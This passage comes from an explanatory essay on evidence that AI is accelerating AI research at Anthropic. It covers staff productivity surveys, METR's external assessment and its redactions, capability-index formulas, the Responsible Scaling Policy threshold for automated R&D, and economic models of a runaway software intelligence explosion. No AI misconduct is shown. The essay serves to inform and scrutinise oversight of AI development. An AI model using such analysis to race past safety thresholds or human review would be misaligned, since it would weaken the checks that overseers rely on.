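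Anthropic's 4-fold figure is probably too high for the same reasons. Anthropic tried to word the question to exclude extra projects, but respondents still had to imagine a month of work without AI, which the 2025 trial suggests people do badly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on an earlier staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions. The March poll had a larger sample, but that doesn't correct an error most respondents share.

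### Work beyond coding

These limits would loosen if AI also became good at the rest of research. Anthropic tested one part of that, choosing what to do next. It picked 129 moments from working sessions in early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

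In all 129 cases, the person had chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 cases where the person had chosen well, and the models beat the person only about 20 percent of the time. Even if half of all research decisions were as poor as those in the first group, a model with these scores would beat the researcher in about 42 percent of cases. The test shows that newer models have better judgment than older ones and that a researcher who is stuck might benefit from asking Claude, but it doesn't show that Claude could take over the decisions.

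Claude has done better when people have set the goal. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak model alone, and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and few research questions come with a score that agents can keep trying to raise. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

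The broadest measure is from September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its model research and development. According to the Associated Press, this means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. "Leads" corresponds to level 4 on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which rated more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them, with 5 meaning that AI needs no people.

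IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated Claude's level of involvement. The share that Claude led had been below 1 percent in February. By August, Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

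This is better evidence about research than a share of code, because it covers the rest of the job too. But it is still a share of work, so it doesn't directly show how much faster people get. If the 26 percent took up 26 percent of people's time, and Claude reduced that to nothing, everyone would be only 1.35 times as fast unless other work sped up too. Claude also graded its own part in the work, and no outsider has published a check of the grades. The rise since February is still hard to dismiss. Anthropic plans to publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), so there should be more data points.

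Anthropic argues that Claude can make a large difference without good research taste because most progress is incremental. The agents' success on the safety problem and Claude's record at speeding up training code both support this argument. But much incremental work is running experiments, and Anthropic acknowledges that these still require compute even when they take almost none of a person's time.

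## Whether AI is speeding up AI progress itself

A lab can do twice as much research and still improve its models no faster than before if new ideas get harder to find or researchers have to wait for chips. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, which spent August 12 to October 29, 2026, inside Anthropic. Its team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use. It also interviewed about fifteen employees.

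METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

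### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to compare models over several years, which no single benchmark can do, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores:

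expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The index is the ability estimates converted to a convenient scale.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

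The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists further reasons 1.9 could be too high, including tuning by Anthropic itself and unusually slow progress there in the earlier period. Models' scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

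Unreleased models make a large difference to the result. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. A gain in index points is not the same as a gain in usefulness, and METR says the link to broader, less clearly defined work is uncertain.

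### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be roughly 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR had no decisive evidence for this split, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

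An obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic trained larger models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that the model's jump might reflect unusually high training compute and so be temporary, but it lacked reliable compute figures. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could have raised the rate of progress only by growing faster.

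Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

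METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The 80 percent figure is therefore an informed judgment by people who saw much more than the public, rather than a published measurement.

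### What a doubled pace would require of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Her calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Researchers improve the software, and more chips increase the compute. Suppose software supplied a share *s* of the old rate of progress and compute growth hasn't changed. For total progress to go *A* times as fast, software progress must speed up by

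*m* = 1 + (*A* − 1) ÷ *s*

If software supplied half of AI progress, it would have to improve 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. These figures match Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, using the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa used for code and other work:

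software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute keeps to its previous trend, labour uplift must be the square of *m*, or about 4 to 9. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be about 10, though the figure could be much higher or lower.

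An uplift of this kind covers everything researchers do, including meetings and thinking. When Anthropic reported a 4-fold uplift for Mythos Preview, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even this was very unlikely.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff now report. This is weak support because the 12 comes from informal polls on the company's internal Slack. EconoTimes describes 12 as the high end of the answers, and METR gave the polls little weight because staff had put little thought into their answers.

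The result also depends heavily on how much faster progress has become. The table shows the results of Cotra's method for the range of speedups METR considers plausible, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. In each cell, the lower figure applies if software supplied two thirds of progress before the speedup, and the higher figure applies if it supplied half.

| Overall pace of progress | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift needed |
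|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 times | 4–5 | 16–25 |

If the pace of progress is 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast, the required uplift is close to Kwa's July estimate of 2 to 2.5. If the pace has doubled, the required uplift is well above every estimate except those from the staff polls. The weight on labour matters just as much. With weights of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on compute, a doubled pace would need an uplift of only about 4 to 5. With the weights reversed, it would need 21 to 39.

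The faster trend begins in October 2025, but in *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI made research engineering only 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast just before the Mythos announcement. If he was even roughly right, AI can't have caused most of the early acceleration, which fits METR's view that other factors helped in late 2025. The case for AI as the main cause depends on the later months, when there are fewer models to measure.

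Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions both Cotra's assumption about experiment compute and METR's 80 percent figure. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on. He uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. If AI raises labour 4-fold and Anthropic raises experiment compute 4-fold too, software progress becomes 4 times as fast, whereas the extra labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent.

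METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this, because experiments use compute too. Anthropic has been buying a lot of it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the quarter's loss to short-term computing contracts, though much of that capacity may have served customers. If Anthropic doubled its experiment compute beyond the old trend, Cotra's formula would need only half as much labour uplift. AI would deserve credit for the extra chips as well if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. Even then, the acceleration would be harder to sustain, because Anthropic would have to keep buying chips at the faster rate.

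### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a formal test for this kind of acceleration. In Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold without AI replacing its researchers. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

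In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that METR was able to read. The central estimate in that version was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

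METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

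The estimates are much closer than these statements suggest, since nobody can reliably tell 1.97 from 2 with an interval as wide as METR's. The public version of the August report was still misleading, because "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a comfortable margin and Anthropic's private estimate left almost none. METR's comparison period may also differ from the "fastest sustained rate" in the policy. If Anthropic had earlier progressed faster than it did during that period, its current pace would be further from the threshold than METR's figure implies.

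### What runaway progress would need

A laboratory that works twice as fast from now on has had a one-time speed-up. Runaway progress requires each improvement in AI to produce enough additional research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Economists often describe this with a simple equation:

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

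Now suppose that AI does all the research, as in the strict sense of self-improvement, on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate then becomes *c* × *S*^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β. The usual way to write this condition is

*r* = λ ÷ β > 1

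For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of software efficiency. If *r* is 1.2 and no effort is duplicated, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 percent less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 percent longer, and progress slows.

Researchers don't know whether *r* is above or below 1. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good development records, and got higher but less certain values for some other kinds of software. Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI, with a middle value of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). That range allows both a runaway process and one that soon fades.

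AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the feedback today is weaker than in this equation. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life". Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations depend on trends continuing through the work that AI has so far been least able to do.

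Compounding should eventually make the rate of progress keep rising, but METR's 1.9 compares only two periods. Mowshowitz points to earlier estimates, in the documents Anthropic publishes with new models, of at least 1.5 in September and about 1.7 later in the autumn. The increase to 1.9 could be the start of a sustained rise, but it could also be noise, because METR's confidence interval includes all three numbers.

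There is better evidence that newer models help researchers more than older ones do. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a task with a clear numerical score, the kind of work Claude already does best. If similar gains extended to the rest of research, they would provide the rising uplift that Cotra's argument depends on.

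### Whether experiments would hold it back

The main objection to runaway progress is that better software doesn't create more chips. AI researchers could multiply quickly, but they would still have to wait for the same machines to run their experiments, which is another case of Amdahl's law. How serious this is depends on how well extra research labour can replace experiments. Cotra's formula puts no limit on the gain from extra labour, but if labour and compute still mattered equally and the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the rate of software progress.

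Defenders of the runaway view reply that researchers can get more out of the same chips. They can choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a long run, stop failing runs early and test ideas on smaller models. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But small tests can't identify ideas that work only at large scale.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, and got opposite answers from two methods. One gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour could readily replace compute. The other accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments and gave an elasticity of about zero.

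According to METR's assessment, if AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to 1.8 times the old rate, software progress would have had to become 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, that could happen only if experiment compute also grew faster than before. Either the compute bottleneck is weaker than that elasticity implies, or Tadepalli is right that more chips for experiments caused much of the speedup. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.
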